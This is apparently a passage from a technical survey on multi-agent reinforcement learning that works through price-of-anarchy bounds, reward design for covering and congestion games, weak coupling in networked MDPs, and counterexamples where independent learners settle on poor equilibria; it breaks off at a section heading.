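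If robots at the same site split its value equally, both going to X is an equilibrium. Each earns 1 there and would also earn 1 at Y, so neither gains by moving, and welfare is 2. If each robot instead receives its marginal contribution, which is the difference reward with the robot's absence as the default, both going to X is no longer an equilibrium. Removing either robot from X does not change welfare, so each earns 0 there and would earn 1 by moving to Y. The only equilibria without randomisation are now the two optimal ones, but there is also a randomised equilibrium in which each robot goes to X with probability 2/3, and its expected welfare is 7/3.

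An equilibrium can still lose half the welfare when each robot's reward is its marginal contribution. Suppose sites X and Y are each worth 1, robot 1 can reach both, and robot 2 can reach only X. If robot 1 is at X and robot 2 is idle, robot 1 earns 1 and would earn the same at Y. Robot 2 earns 0 and would still earn 0 if it joined robot 1 at X. Neither robot can gain by moving, so this is an equilibrium, with a welfare of 1. The welfare would be 2 if robot 1 were at Y and robot 2 at X.

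No covering game with marginal contributions does worse than 1/2. At any joint position s, the robots' rewards add up to at most W(s), because each robot is rewarded only for sites that no other robot covers. If each robot switches alone to its position in s*, the rewards after switching add up to at least W(s*) − W(s), because each site covered in s* but not in s gives its full value to at least one robot. The total gain from switching is therefore at least W(s*) − 2W(s). This is the smoothness inequality with λ = μ = 1, which gives the bound of 1/2.

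Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to a dynamic version, in which robots move around a grid and collect the value of the cells they cover at every step. They compare three reward designs. Giving each robot the total welfare produces the same equilibria as giving it its marginal contribution, so both designs guarantee 1/2. The third design, utility sharing, gives each robot at a cell a fraction f(k) of the cell's value when k robots cover it. With f(1) = 1, f(2) ≈ 0.42, f(3) ≈ 0.25 and so on, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

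A compromise value of f(2) = 0.42 removes the bad equilibria of both equal splitting and marginal contributions. Equal splitting gives each of two robots at a site 0.5 of its value, which makes crowding too attractive in the example with X worth 2. At 0.42, robots that share X get 0.84 each, less than the 1 available at Y. Marginal contributions give each of two robots at a site 0, so in the other example robot 2 has no reason to leave its idle position. At 0.42, it gets 0.42 by going to X, and robot 1 then moves to Y.

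A design with a better guarantee over all games can still give a worse outcome in a particular game. Suppose X is worth 3 and Y is worth 1. Two robots that share X under this design get about 1.25 each, and neither gains by moving to Y. The only equilibrium therefore has both robots at X, with a welfare of 3, while the optimum is 4. If each robot's utility were its marginal contribution to welfare, the optimum would be an equilibrium.

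The simulation by Zhang and colleagues used three robots on a 7 × 7 grid for ten steps, with nine valuable cells in three of the corners. Each robot made its chosen move with probability 2/3 and otherwise moved in a random direction. All three designs reached a welfare of about 50, compared with a reported optimum of about 70, so the difference between the guarantees of 1/2 and 0.63 did not show up. The runs did not test that difference, because the guarantees concern the worst equilibrium and the runs show only the equilibria that learning found.

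The learning guarantee was even further from what happened in practice. The theoretical number of samples grows as 1/c⁶, where c is a lower bound on the probability that a robot is in any given cell at any given step. For this grid, the paper's value of c makes that factor more than 10⁵⁶, yet 40 rounds of policy updates were enough.

### Good bounds at every step are not enough

The smoothness condition compares all pairs of outcomes, including those that are not equilibria. A simpler method, which treats each time step as a separate one-shot game and uses the lowest price of anarchy as a bound for the whole, does not work in general. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample with two agents who always share the same reward.

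At the first step, each agent chooses A or B. Choosing A puts it in state X for the next two steps, and choosing B puts it in state Y. The shared rewards are as follows.

| Agents' states | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both X | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One X, one Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both Y | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If step 2 were a separate game, its worst equilibrium would be for each agent to pick X or Y with equal probability. The expected reward would be 1 and the optimum 2, so the price of anarchy would be 1/2. At step 3, Y is better for each agent whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the optimum and the price of anarchy is 1. In the whole game, however, it is an equilibrium for each agent to choose A with probability 3/4. An agent then expects a total of 1.75 from either choice, while the optimum is 4. The price of anarchy is therefore 7/16, lower than for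 either step alone.

The agents make one choice that counts at both steps, so an equilibrium of the whole game need not be an equilibrium at either step. In this example they expect only 0.5 at step 3, a quarter of what they would get at that step's only equilibrium. The example has decoupled dynamics and no conflict of interest, but even then a designer cannot certify the whole game by checking each step's equilibria. Smoothness avoids the problem because its inequality holds even when the agents are not at an equilibrium of that step.

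### When one agent's actions change another's state

Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, do not require decoupled dynamics. They apply smoothness to long-run values instead of immediate rewards. For every state s and every pair of joint policies π and π*, their condition is

Σᵢ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) ≥ α V(s; π*) − β V(s; π),

where V without a subscript is the sum of the agents' values. The price of anarchy is then at least α/(1 + β). The proof is short because the condition already includes every effect that one agent has on another's future.

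The condition is hard to check. Finding the value of a single joint policy means solving a system of equations with one unknown for every joint state, which is infeasible for the network of 20 junctions. The inequality also has to hold for all pairs of policies. The version by Zhang and colleagues can be checked using only the reward and welfare functions, and for covering games the check takes a few lines of algebra.

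Chen and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that treats rewards and transitions separately, but it is very restrictive. For rewards, it requires constants λ and μ such that, in every state,

λ × (total reward under π*) ≤ Σᵢ (agent i's reward if it alone switches to π*) ≤ μ × (total reward under π).

Since this must hold for all pairs of policies, no joint action can yield less than λ/μ of the reward that any other yields in the same state. A covering game in which robots can stay idle violates this condition, because total reward is 0 when all of them are idle, and any one of them could earn something by moving. Where the condition holds, the agents can hardly do badly in any given state, whatever they choose.

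D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take a middle course. They allow agents to affect a shared state but limit how much any one of them can do so. In their games, the next state depends on a weighted average of the agents' actions, as when congestion depends on the share of traffic on each road. If the immediate rewards are smooth in every state, expected welfare in each state that occurs is at least

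λ/(1 + μ) × (welfare of the best joint action in that state) − error,

where the error is at most γ/((1 − γ)(1 + μ)) times the sum of the agents' individual influences. An agent's influence is the largest change it can cause in the probability of any set of next states.

Suppose 100 agents each earn at most 1 per period, λ = μ = 1, and each has an influence of at most 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the error is 4.5. If the best joint action earns 100, the guarantee is 45.5. With ten agents, each with an influence of 0.1, the error is still 4.5, but welfare is at most 10, so the guarantee is only 0.5. The guarantee for the 100 agents also falls to 0.5 if γ is 0.99. The theorem therefore suits large populations and short horizons.

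Its benchmark is the best welfare available in the current state, which is weaker than the team optimum. In one of D'Andrea and Light's examples, agents share a resource that is either in good condition or degraded, and heavier use makes degradation more likely. If overuse keeps the resource degraded most of the time, the agents can still meet the bound by doing reasonably well in that state. The assumption that keeps the error small makes overuse more likely, because an agent with almost no influence on the resource has almost no reason to protect it.

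### Agents that never settle

D'Andrea and Light's bound applies to a weaker kind of equilibrium than Nash. They prove that the average behaviour of two standard types of learning algorithm approaches this equilibrium in any finite discounted game. Smoothness bounds also cover learning agents in repeated one-shot games. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, study agents that do nearly as well over time as their best fixed action would have done. In a smooth cost game, these agents' average total cost approaches the bound that holds for equilibria, up to an arbitrarily small loss. Each agent needs to see only the cost of the action it took.

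Other ways of adapting have no such guarantee. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (2024) constructs a smooth game in which agents that keep switching to their best responses end up cycling through joint actions that all have zero welfare. Such processes do have guarantees if each agent's utility stays close enough to welfare. A designer who relies on a price-of-anarchy bound therefore needs to know both what rewards the controllers receive and how they update their policies.

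### How large the loss can be

In congestion games, users choose sets of resources, such as the links on a route, and the cost of each resource depends on how many users choose it. If costs rise linearly with use, the price of anarchy is 4/3 when each user is a negligible part of the traffic, as in Pigou's network, and 2.5 when each user is a significant part of it.

Three drivers are enough to reach a ratio of 2.5. Suppose the delay on each link equals the number of drivers on it. Each driver has a short route of two links, which doesn't overlap with the other short routes, and a long route of three links taken from the other drivers' short routes. If all take their short routes, each has a delay of 2. If all take their long routes, each uses two links that each carry one other driver and a third link alone, for a delay of 5. A driver who switches back to the short route joins two drivers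 on one link and one on the other, for a delay of 3 + 2 = 5, so nobody gains by switching. The total delay is then 15 instead of 6.

The loss grows quickly as delays rise more steeply. Chandan and colleagues give a worst-case ratio of 9.58 for quadratic delays and 267.64 for polynomials of degree four. The standard formula that US road engineers use for delay is also a polynomial of degree four, but its shape lowers the ratio to about 36 for up to 50 users. Each ratio is the worst over all networks with that kind of delay, and many networks will lose far less.

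### Choosing rewards to improve the worst case

Chandan and colleagues obtain these values from a linear programme that gives the exact price of anarchy for a whole class of games. Its size grows only with the square of the number of agents because each resource's contribution in these games depends only on how many agents use it, so the programme doesn't have to list joint actions. A second linear programme finds the rewards or tolls with the best worst-case guarantee.

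A marginal-cost toll, the equivalent of a difference reward, charges each driver for the delay imposed on others, so a driver's total cost equals that driver's effect on the system's cost. These tolls make the lowest-cost allocation an equilibrium, but they also allow worse equilibria than before. Because the price of anarchy depends only on the worst equilibrium, marginal-cost tolls raise it from 2.5 to 3 when delays are linear. The best tolls that depend only on conditions on each link lower it to 2.012, and even fixed charges can lower it to 2.15. A designer who expects the controllers to find a good equilibrium might still prefer marginal-cost tolls.

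Chandan and colleagues compared the best reward design with giving every agent the total welfare as its reward. Over 100,000 randomly generated welfare functions with diminishing returns, the best design improved the guarantee by a factor of about 1.14 on average.

These programmes require the designer to know the form of the costs or welfare in advance. Gemp and colleagues instead let agents adjust their own rewards during learning. Each agent estimates an upper bound on a local price of anarchy, which covers only the joint strategies between the current one and the next update. It uses this estimate to adjust how much of the others' losses it adds to its own. The method improved outcomes in several simulated games, including a traffic network, but a local bound cannot rule out a much worse equilibrium elsewhere.

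Rewards that depend on other agents' actions also require information about those actions. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) extends optimal reward design to agents whose rewards can depend only on the agents they observe. It considers only one-shot games and equilibria in which agents do not randomise. In covering games, rewards designed with full information can guarantee about 0.63 of the optimal welfare. If even one agent cannot observe one other, no reward design can guarantee more than 1/2.

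The earlier example with two sites worth 1 each shows why. Suppose robot 2 is at X, and robot 1 can reach both sites but cannot observe robot 2. Robot 1's reward must be the same at X as at Y, because the sites have equal value and robot 1 observes nothing else that distinguishes them. Having both robots at X is therefore an equilibrium under any design, and it yields half the optimal welfare.

If at least one agent in every pair observes the other, marginal contributions still achieve 1/2. But if three of ten agents observe no one, while the other seven observe them, the best possible guarantee falls to 1/4, which marginal contributions achieve. Singh and Brown prove that when welfare grows more than proportionally with the number of agents at a site, the best worst-case design can have each agent ignore the others, so losing communication does not lower the guarantee.

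The robots of Zhang and colleagues also act without observing each other, yet their guarantee is 0.63. It is higher because the rewards they learn from depend on how many robots cover each cell, even though each robot chooses its moves from its own position alone. If a designer can compute such rewards during training, in a simulator or at a central station, the controllers can later run on local information and keep the higher guarantee. If each controller must compute its reward from its own observations, the lower limits of Singh and Brown apply.

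## Theorems on weak coupling: when distant agents can be ignored

In the covering games, rewarding each robot for its marginal contribution guaranteed at least half of the best possible welfare, because a robot adds less at a site where other robots already are. The same guarantee holds for many other team rewards with diminishing returns. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2021) describes how a designer can obtain it by solving one agent's local MDP at a time.

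### Diminishing returns

The guarantee has three conditions. The agents have decoupled dynamics, and an extra agent never lowers the team's reward. The reward f is also submodular, the formal term for diminishing returns:

f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T) whenever T contains all of S.

An extra action v adds at least as much to a group of actions S as to a larger group T that includes S.

The agents take turns updating their policies. While the others keep their policies fixed, one agent solves a local MDP. The reward for each state and action in this MDP is the team's reward, averaged over the other agents' long-run distribution of states. The agent adopts the solution if it raises the team's average reward. The procedure stops at a Nash equilibrium.

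The agents must take turns re-planning. Suppose two robots are at site X and an equally valuable site Y is empty. If both re-plan at once, both move to Y, and in the next round both move back. If one re-plans first, it moves to Y and the other stays.

The result is at least half the team optimum for the same reason as in covering games. Because returns diminish, the robots' marginal contributions add up to at most the team's current reward. If each robot switched alone to its policy from the team optimum, their contributions after these separate switches would add up to at least the optimal reward minus the current reward. No robot gains by switching, so the optimal reward is at most twice the current reward.

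The proof needs decoupled dynamics so that one agent's switch does not change how the others move. Its key step is that diminishing returns in each state carry over to long-run values, a result Sahabandu and colleagues credit to Kumar, Varakantham and Kumar (2017). An agent switches only if the value rises by at least a fraction ε, which limits the number of rounds. With m agents, the guarantee is 1/(2 + εm), or about 0.48 for ten agents and ε = 0.01.

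### When dynamics are only nearly decoupled

Robots that share a corridor slow each other down, so their dynamics are not quite decoupled. Sahabandu and colleagues measure this coupling by δ, the most that the other agents can change the probability that one agent's next state falls in any given set. They plan as if the dynamics were decoupled, using transition probabilities averaged over what the others might do, and then bound the resulting error.

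The probabilities for the team's next joint state are wrong by at most mδ. A small error at each step can build up in a system that is slow to forget its past, so the bound also includes a factor λ, which measures how sensitive the long-run behaviour is to such errors. If R is the gap between the highest and lowest team reward, the value of any joint policy in the simplified model is wrong by at most 2λmδR. Applying this to both the chosen policies and the team optimum gives

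welfare ≥ ½ × (team optimum) − 3λmδR.

This guarantee disappears quickly as δ grows. With ten agents, δ = 0.01 and λ = 1 (the value for a system whose next state does not depend on its current one), the error term is 0.3R. If the lowest reward is 0 and the team optimum earns R at every step, the guarantee is 0.2R, and it reaches zero when δ is about 0.017.

The method did much better than that in simulation. On small grids with two to four robots, it earned between 91 and 100 per cent of the reward from an exact solution of the whole system. With two robots on a 10 × 10 grid, it took about an eighth of the time and 0.1 per cent of the memory. In a patrolling problem, it earned more than 99 per cent of the exact solution's reward. A patrol unit reached its chosen location with probability 0.9 if no other unit chose it and 0.81 otherwise, so δ was at least 0.09, and the bound guarantees almost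 nothing at that level of coupling. These examples are too small to show whether performance stays this high in large teams, where no exact solution is available for comparison.

### How far a disturbance travels

The bound for nearly decoupled dynamics treats all other agents alike, but in a network, an agent's neighbours may affect it strongly and distant agents hardly at all. Qu and colleagues formalize this with their exponential decay property.

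Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of agent i's own rewards when the network starts in joint state s, the agents take joint action a, and they follow fixed local policies from then on. Now change the starting states and actions of agents more than k hops away from agent i. The property holds with constants c and ρ < 1 if, for every k and all local policies, any such change alters Qᵢ by at most

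c ρᵏ⁺¹.

When rewards are discounted, every networked MDP has this property. Agent i's state at step 1 depends only on the starting states and actions of agents within one hop. Its state at step 2 depends on those agents' states at step 1, and therefore on the starting states and actions of agents within two hops. By the same reasoning, the starting state or action of an agent more than k hops away cannot affect agent i before step k + 1. This argument requires local policies, because an agent that could observe the whole network would react to a distant change immediately.

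From step k + 1 onwards, the worst case is that the change alters every reward by the full amount. If rewards lie between 0 and r, the total effect is at most

r γᵏ⁺¹ + r γᵏ⁺² + r γᵏ⁺³ + … = r/(1 − γ) × γᵏ⁺¹.

The property therefore holds with c = r/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ, however strongly neighbours affect each other.

This bound is general but loose. With γ = 0.9 and r = 1, no value can exceed 10, yet the bound is still about 3.1 at 10 hops and falls below 0.1 only at 43. In a large square grid of roads, 221 junctions lie within 10 hops of a given junction, including itself, and 3,785 lie within 43. In a 5 × 5 grid, opposite corners are only 8 hops apart, so leaving out any junction means stopping at 7 hops or fewer, where the bound is at least 4.3. Discounting alone therefore rarely justifies ignoring distant agents, even though it proves that they matter less.

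### Decay without discounting

Many networks run indefinitely, and their designers care about average throughput or delay. In these averages, a late effect counts as much as an early one. Suppose each agent in a long line copies its upstream neighbour's state, and the first agent's state is random at every step. A difference in one agent's state then reaches the agent a hundred hops downstream a hundred steps later, at full strength.

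*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires the influence to weaken as it spreads. The interaction coefficient Cᵢⱼ is the most that a change in agent j's current state can alter the probability of any set of next states for agent i. Cᵢᵢ is the same bound for a change in agent i's own state and action. If each agent's coefficients add up to at most ρ < 1, a disturbance is multiplied by at most ρ at every step, so its effect t steps later is at most ρᵗ. Adding up the effects from step k + 1 onward gives the exponential decay property with c = r/(1 − ρ).

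With r = 1 and coefficients that sum to at most 0.5, the bound at 4 hops is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625. Weak interactions also tighten the bound for discounted systems, because the discount factor and the interaction strength multiply. At γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the decay rate is 0.45, and the bound at 10 hops drops from 3.1 with discounting alone to about 0.0003.

Suppose each node in the epidemic from earlier has three neighbours, and the transmission rate is 0.2, which the nodes can't change. Each neighbour contributes 0.2 to the sum, and the node's own state contributes 0.3 if an infected node recovers with probability 0.7 per step. The sum is 0.9, so the condition holds, but the bound is no better than the one from discounting at γ = 0.9. If the recovery probability is 0.6 or less, the condition fails.

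Queues fail the condition even before neighbours are counted. If a junction can release at most three cars per step and starts with nine waiting, it will have at least six at the next step. If it starts empty and at most three cars can arrive, it will have at most three. These outcomes don't overlap, so the junction's own coefficient is already 1. Batteries that charge slowly have the same problem. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so influence may still fade with distance in such systems, but this theorem can't be used to prove it.

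Qu and colleagues found that decay was common in numerical tests on lines of ten agents with random transition probabilities. But a randomly generated agent's state tends to stop affecting its later states quickly, unlike a queue's.

They also argue that decay can't hold in general for average rewards, because these problems include graph colouring, in which neighbours must choose different colours, and finding a valid colouring is hard in the worst case. However, in their construction, agents more than one hop away have no effect on an agent's value when the policies are fixed, so decay is as strong as it could be even though the best joint policy is hard to find. The exponential decay property makes a given set of policies easier to evaluate, which is a different task from finding the best set.

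### Learning from a neighbourhood

To evaluate a policy during learning, each agent can replace the table of Qᵢ for the whole network with a truncated value function, which keeps only the states and actions of agents within k hops and fixes or averages over the rest. Under the exponential decay property, the truncation error is at most cρᵏ⁺¹.

Qu and colleagues build an actor-critic method on this idea. Each agent has a critic, which estimates its truncated value function, and an actor, which adjusts its policy. After every step, the critic moves its estimate for the neighbourhood's previous state and action towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state and action. The actor then adds up the estimates of all agents within k hops and makes actions with high totals more likely. It can leave out agents further away because their truncated values do not depend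 on this agent's action. Agents must communicate across k hops during training, but afterwards each one needs only its own state to choose an action. At k = 0, the method is independent learning.

The theorem guarantees that the joint policies get close to a stationary point on average. The error shrinks as ρᵏ⁺¹, but the constants in front are large. With γ = 0.9, r = 1 and no decay beyond discounting, the truncation part of the bound on the squared gradient exceeds the largest possible squared gradient until k reaches 67 hops. If the interaction coefficients also sum to at most 0.5, 6 hops are enough for an informative bound.

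A larger neighbourhood also needs far more data, because the proof requires agents to visit every combination of states and actions in it. On a grid of junctions, each with ten possible queue lengths and two actions, a one-hop neighbourhood has 3.2 million combinations and a two-hop neighbourhood has about 8 × 10¹⁶. The method therefore suits sparse networks in which influence fades within a hop or two.

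Some systems seem to behave this way. Qu and colleagues tested a line of eight agents in which only the first earned a reward, but that reward depended on what all the others did. The gap to the known optimum shrank roughly exponentially as k rose to 4 and then stopped shrinking, and they attribute this plateau to harder training and noise. In a wireless network with 36 users, including one hop of neighbours improved on independent learning, and a second hop added little.

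### Three sources of error

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, replace the table with a weighted sum of a limited number of features, which are numerical summaries of the neighbourhood's state and actions. They then bound how far the policies are from a stationary point after a finite number of steps. With average rewards and interaction coefficients that sum to less than 1, the squared gradient is at most a constant times

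learning error + (feature error)² + ρ²⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.

The learning error comes from limited data and from policies that change while the critics are still evaluating them. With step sizes that shrink over time, this error falls more slowly than T^(−1/4) after T steps, so halving it takes more than 16 times as many steps. The bound applies to the best joint policy reached during training, not necessarily the last. The feature error is the gap between the truncated value function and the closest approximation that the best weights can produce. The localisation error, the last term, comes from ignoring agents more than k hops away.

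More data reduces only the learning error. A larger k reduces the localisation error, but the same number of features must then describe more agents, so the feature error may rise. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of machines that need maintenance. Each machine is either healthy or not and decides at every step whether to intervene, at a cost. Its health also depends on the health and previous actions of adjacent machines. The simulation uses paths and square grids of up to 64 machines, and training lasts 3,000 steps.

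On paths, with 16 features per critic, the average reward per unit was 0.676 at k = 1 but only 0.392 at k = 3. The k = 3 average had a large uncertainty (±0.148 over 12 runs), which suggests that some runs learned well and others hardly at all. With 32 features, k = 3 matched k = 1. On grids, neighbourhoods of two or three hops scored about 0.058 with 16 features and needed 64 to match k = 1. Larger neighbourhoods at best matched k = 1, so a designer would have gained nothing by using them.

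Critics that used full tables did badly, reaching at most 0.369 on paths, probably because the tables were so large. Each unit has eight combinations of health, previous action and current action, so the seven units in a k = 3 neighbourhood on a path have about 2.1 million. A run of 3,000 steps can visit only a tiny fraction of them.

### The entropy remedy

Even without error from these sources, the method would guarantee only a stationary point. Two examples by Zhang and colleagues show that such a point can be a poor equilibrium or not an equilibrium.

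The remedy is to reward randomness. The entropy of a policy in a given state, −Σ p log p over the probabilities p of its actions, is highest when all actions are equally likely. The new objective is average welfare plus ι times a weighted sum of these entropies, with fixed weights for each agent's local states. Entropy is a concave function of the policy, so if ι is large enough, the new objective has a single peak and gradient ascent can no longer get stuck on a lower one.

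The two junctions that share a reward of 10 for long signal cycles and 1 for short ones illustrate both the benefit and the price. If they run long cycles with probabilities p and q, their expected reward is

10pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Adding the entropy terms makes the objective concave once ι reaches 2.75. At the objective's maximum, each junction runs long cycles with probability 0.97, so the junctions escape the poor equilibrium. Their expected reward is about 9.4, which is 6 per cent below the optimum because their choices are still slightly random.

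But suppose long cycles are worth 1.1 instead of 10. The objective becomes concave at ι = 0.525, and at its peak each junction runs long cycles with probability 0.75. Learning reaches this global optimum of the changed objective, but the junctions then often choose different cycles. Their expected reward is about 0.68, less than the 1 they would have earned at the poor equilibrium the remedy was meant to prevent.

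The general theorem requires ι times the smallest state weight to exceed a bound on the curvature of average welfare. For an agent with ten local states, the smallest weight is at most 0.1, so ι must be more than ten times the curvature bound. The theorem also assumes that the probability of each action never falls below a fixed positive minimum during learning. Under these conditions, the guarantee applies to the last joint policy instead of the best one found during learning, although the feature and localisation errors remain. Zhang and colleagues say this is not a universal fix because it needs strong regularisation.

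### Continuous states and new environments

Temperatures, voltages and vehicle speeds vary continuously, so a table can't list all their values. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs*, instead build features from the transition probabilities. If the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of features of the current state and action, then an agent's value function is its immediate reward plus a weighted sum of the same features. The number of features for the whole network would grow exponentially with the number of agents, so Ren and colleagues use the exponential decay property to keep only the features of each agent's neighbourhood. In simulations of heating in buildings and of coupled oscillators, which can represent generators on a power grid, these features worked better than generic neural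 networks.

*Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to the learned policies, using waves with random frequencies as features. It bounds how far the policies are from a stationary point. Part of this bound shrinks with more optimisation steps and data. The rest comes from ignoring distant agents' states, using finitely many features and leaving distant rewards out of the gradient. For a fixed neighbourhood and number of features, the data needed to bring the squared gradient within ε of this remaining error grows roughly as 1/ε².

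Their assumptions are demanding. The designer must know the local dynamics and rewards and be able to draw independent samples of the states that the current policies produce, which usually requires a simulator. The theory also excludes a common type of controller that draws an action from a normal distribution and squeezes it into the allowed range, because its gradients can be arbitrarily large near the limits. Wang and colleagues provide a statistical check that can be used during training to test one assumption, that the data vary enough to determine the feature weights. A good result applies only to the policies visited in that run.

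A network can also change after training. *Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers environments that share equations and differ only in one hidden factor per agent. Its method first learns which variables affect which others, and keeps only those that can influence an agent's reward within k hops. It then trains policies across several environments, with the hidden factors as an input. In a new environment, the agents estimate the factors from a few runs and adjust their behaviour without training from scratch.

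Dropping the other variables makes the value functions much smaller, but it doubles the general truncation bound to 2r/(1 − γ) × γᵏ⁺¹. With γ = 0.9 and r = 1, this is about 6.3 at 10 hops, out of a maximum of 10. The guarantee for new environments also requires that they come from the same distribution as the training environments and have the same pattern of influence between variables. Wet roads that make every queue clear more slowly could meet these conditions, but a closed road would not, because it changes which junctions affect each other.

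## Counterexamples and hardness results: how local optimisation fails

The theorems on rewards, equilibria and weak coupling all have conditions, some of which may only make a proof easier. We can find out which ones matter by dropping a condition and looking for the smallest system that then fails. Learning in these systems either settles on a poor outcome or never settles. Hardness results limit how far a designer can avoid both problems by computing the best joint policy in advance.

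### Stuck on the worse option

Two junctions that both run short signal cycles can get stuck doing so. The entropy remedy of Zhang and colleagues can remove such traps, though with a drawback. They also show when learning leads agents into one. In their example, two agents each choose a or b, and both receive the same reward: 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if their choices differ. The system has a single state, so neither the state nor the reward is hidden from either agent.

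Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two agents choose a. Both choose a with probability pq and both choose b with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so the average reward is

J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

The derivative of J is 3q − 1 with respect to p and 3p − 1 with respect to q. Both are negative when p and q are below 1/3, so each agent chooses action a less often, which makes action a even less rewarding for the other. Gradient ascent then ends at p = q = 0, where J = 1, although J would be 2 at p = q = 1.

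Suppose each agent tries action a one time in a hundred. Their choices differ in about 2 per cent of rounds, and each mismatch lowers their reward by 1. Both try a in only one round in 10,000, which raises their reward by 1, so the mismatches dominate the gradient.

A single controller in charge of both agents could escape by moving probability directly from (b, b) to (a, a), and J would increase throughout. Separate agents cannot do this, because the probability of (a, a) is always the product of p and q. This violates single-agent theory's assumption that a policy can give any probability to any joint action.

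The outcome depends on where the agents start. If they follow the exact gradient of J in very small steps, they reach the worse outcome whenever p + q starts below 2/3, which is true of 2/9 of all starting points. If (a, a) earned 10 instead of 2, that share would fall below 2 per cent. Agents that start undecided, at p = q = 1/2, reach the better outcome with either payoff. The danger is greater for controllers that take over from an existing rule. For example, junctions that have run short cycles for years start close to the worse outcome.

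Starting undecided helps less when the agents' rewards can differ. Suppose b gives an agent a reward of 3 whatever the other does, while a gives it 4 if the other also chooses a and 0 otherwise. Choosing a has the higher expected reward only if the other agent chooses a with probability above 3/4, so undecided agents drift towards b, and welfare is 6 instead of 8. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists this among the known failures of independent learning. Noisy learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the safer one when the other agent is unpredictable, even if another equilibrium gives both agents a higher reward.

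The trap also exists in networked MDPs where each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. Zhang and colleagues construct a system that we can picture as two robots. Each can earn 1 per step by working alone or go to a meeting point, where it earns nothing while it waits. Once both are there, each moves with probability 0.9 to a state worth 10. Together, the robots average 6.18 per step if they always head for the meeting point and 1.87 if they always choose to work alone. But if both start by working alone almost all the time, gradient learning provably leads them to do so even more.

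Planning algorithms may be as vulnerable as gradient learners, even though they can change a whole policy at once. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) analyses a method in which agents take turns picking their best action in every state, given the other agents' current policies. With ten agents and five possible moves each, each round compares 50 options per state instead of almost ten million joint actions. Bertsekas proves that the cost never rises and that the method stops after finitely many rounds, provided that agents keep their current action when it ties for best.

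The method stops at an agent-by-agent optimal policy, meaning one that no single agent can improve. When the agents share a cost, this is a Nash equilibrium, so it need not be the team optimum. In one of Bertsekas's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. The cost is 0 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 2 if they differ. If both start at 0, neither ever moves. Suppose instead that agent 1 starts at 1 and agent 2 at 0. If agent 1 goes first, it switches to 0 and they are stuck at a cost of 1. If agent 2 goes first, it switches to 1 and the cost falls to 0.

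Bertsekas suspects that such traps are rare in practice when agents improve a simple starting rule once, because a simple rule is unlikely to be agent-by-agent optimal already. This is less reassuring if the agents keep improving their policies, since by his theorem they stop only at an agent-by-agent optimal policy. In some problems, every agent-by-agent optimal policy is also optimal for the team. His example is smooth, strictly convex costs, for which changing one variable at a time leads to the minimum.

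### When a zero gradient proves nothing

In the coordination example, learning at least reached an equilibrium. Even that guarantee can fail when agents do not observe the whole state. Zhang and colleagues show this with two agents, only the first of which has any choices. The second agent's state is one of three positions on a line. At each step, the first agent moves that state one position left or right, without seeing where it is. An outward move from either end leaves the state unchanged. The reward is 1 at either end and 0 in the middle.

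Let p be the probability of a push to the left. In the long run, the object must leave the left end for the middle as often as it makes the opposite move, and the same holds at the right end. These two conditions give the fraction of time it spends in the middle:

m = p(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − p)).

The average reward is 1 − m. At p = 1/2, the object spends a third of its time in each position, and the reward is 2/3. At p = 1/4, m falls to 3/13 and the reward rises to 10/13, or about 0.77. The agent can therefore increase the reward by changing only its own policy, even though the gradient at p = 1/2 is zero.

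To see why, compare one deliberate push to the left with one random push from the current policy, assuming that the agent goes back to that policy afterwards. The deliberate push adds 1/3 to the long-run total if the object is at the left end, because it stays there. It makes no difference in the middle, and it loses 1/3 at the right end. Each position is equally likely, so the average gain is

1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−1/3) = 0.

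The agent cannot tell the two ends apart, so its gradient contains only this average. The effects cancel even when the agent knows the exact long-run value of every state and action, so better estimates would not help. The equivalence between stationary points and equilibria assumed that all agents observe the state, and this agent does not.

The example proves that a policy with zero gradient need not be an equilibrium, but it does not show that learners get stuck. Pushing left and right equally often (p = 1/2) is the worst policy available, since the reward rises towards 1 as p approaches 0 or 1. Any small disturbance, including noise in an estimated gradient, moves the agent away from p = 1/2, and gradient ascent then moves it further.

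In a variant of the coordination example, learning can settle on a stable but suboptimal policy. Suppose one agent makes two choices in a row and cannot tell which of the two it is making. It earns 2 if it chooses a both times, 1 if it chooses b both times, and 0 otherwise. If it chooses a with probability p each time, its expected reward is 2p² + (1 − p)², which falls as p rises towards 1/3. Learning that starts with p below 1/3 therefore ends at p = 0 with a reward of 1, although the agent could earn 2 by changing only its own policy.

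Memory would solve both problems. In the variant, the agent only needs to remember whether it has already chosen. On the line, two pushes to the left move the object to the left end from any position, so an agent that remembers its last two pushes can sometimes determine where the object is. Controllers that react only to their current local state cannot use this information.

### When everyone adapts at once

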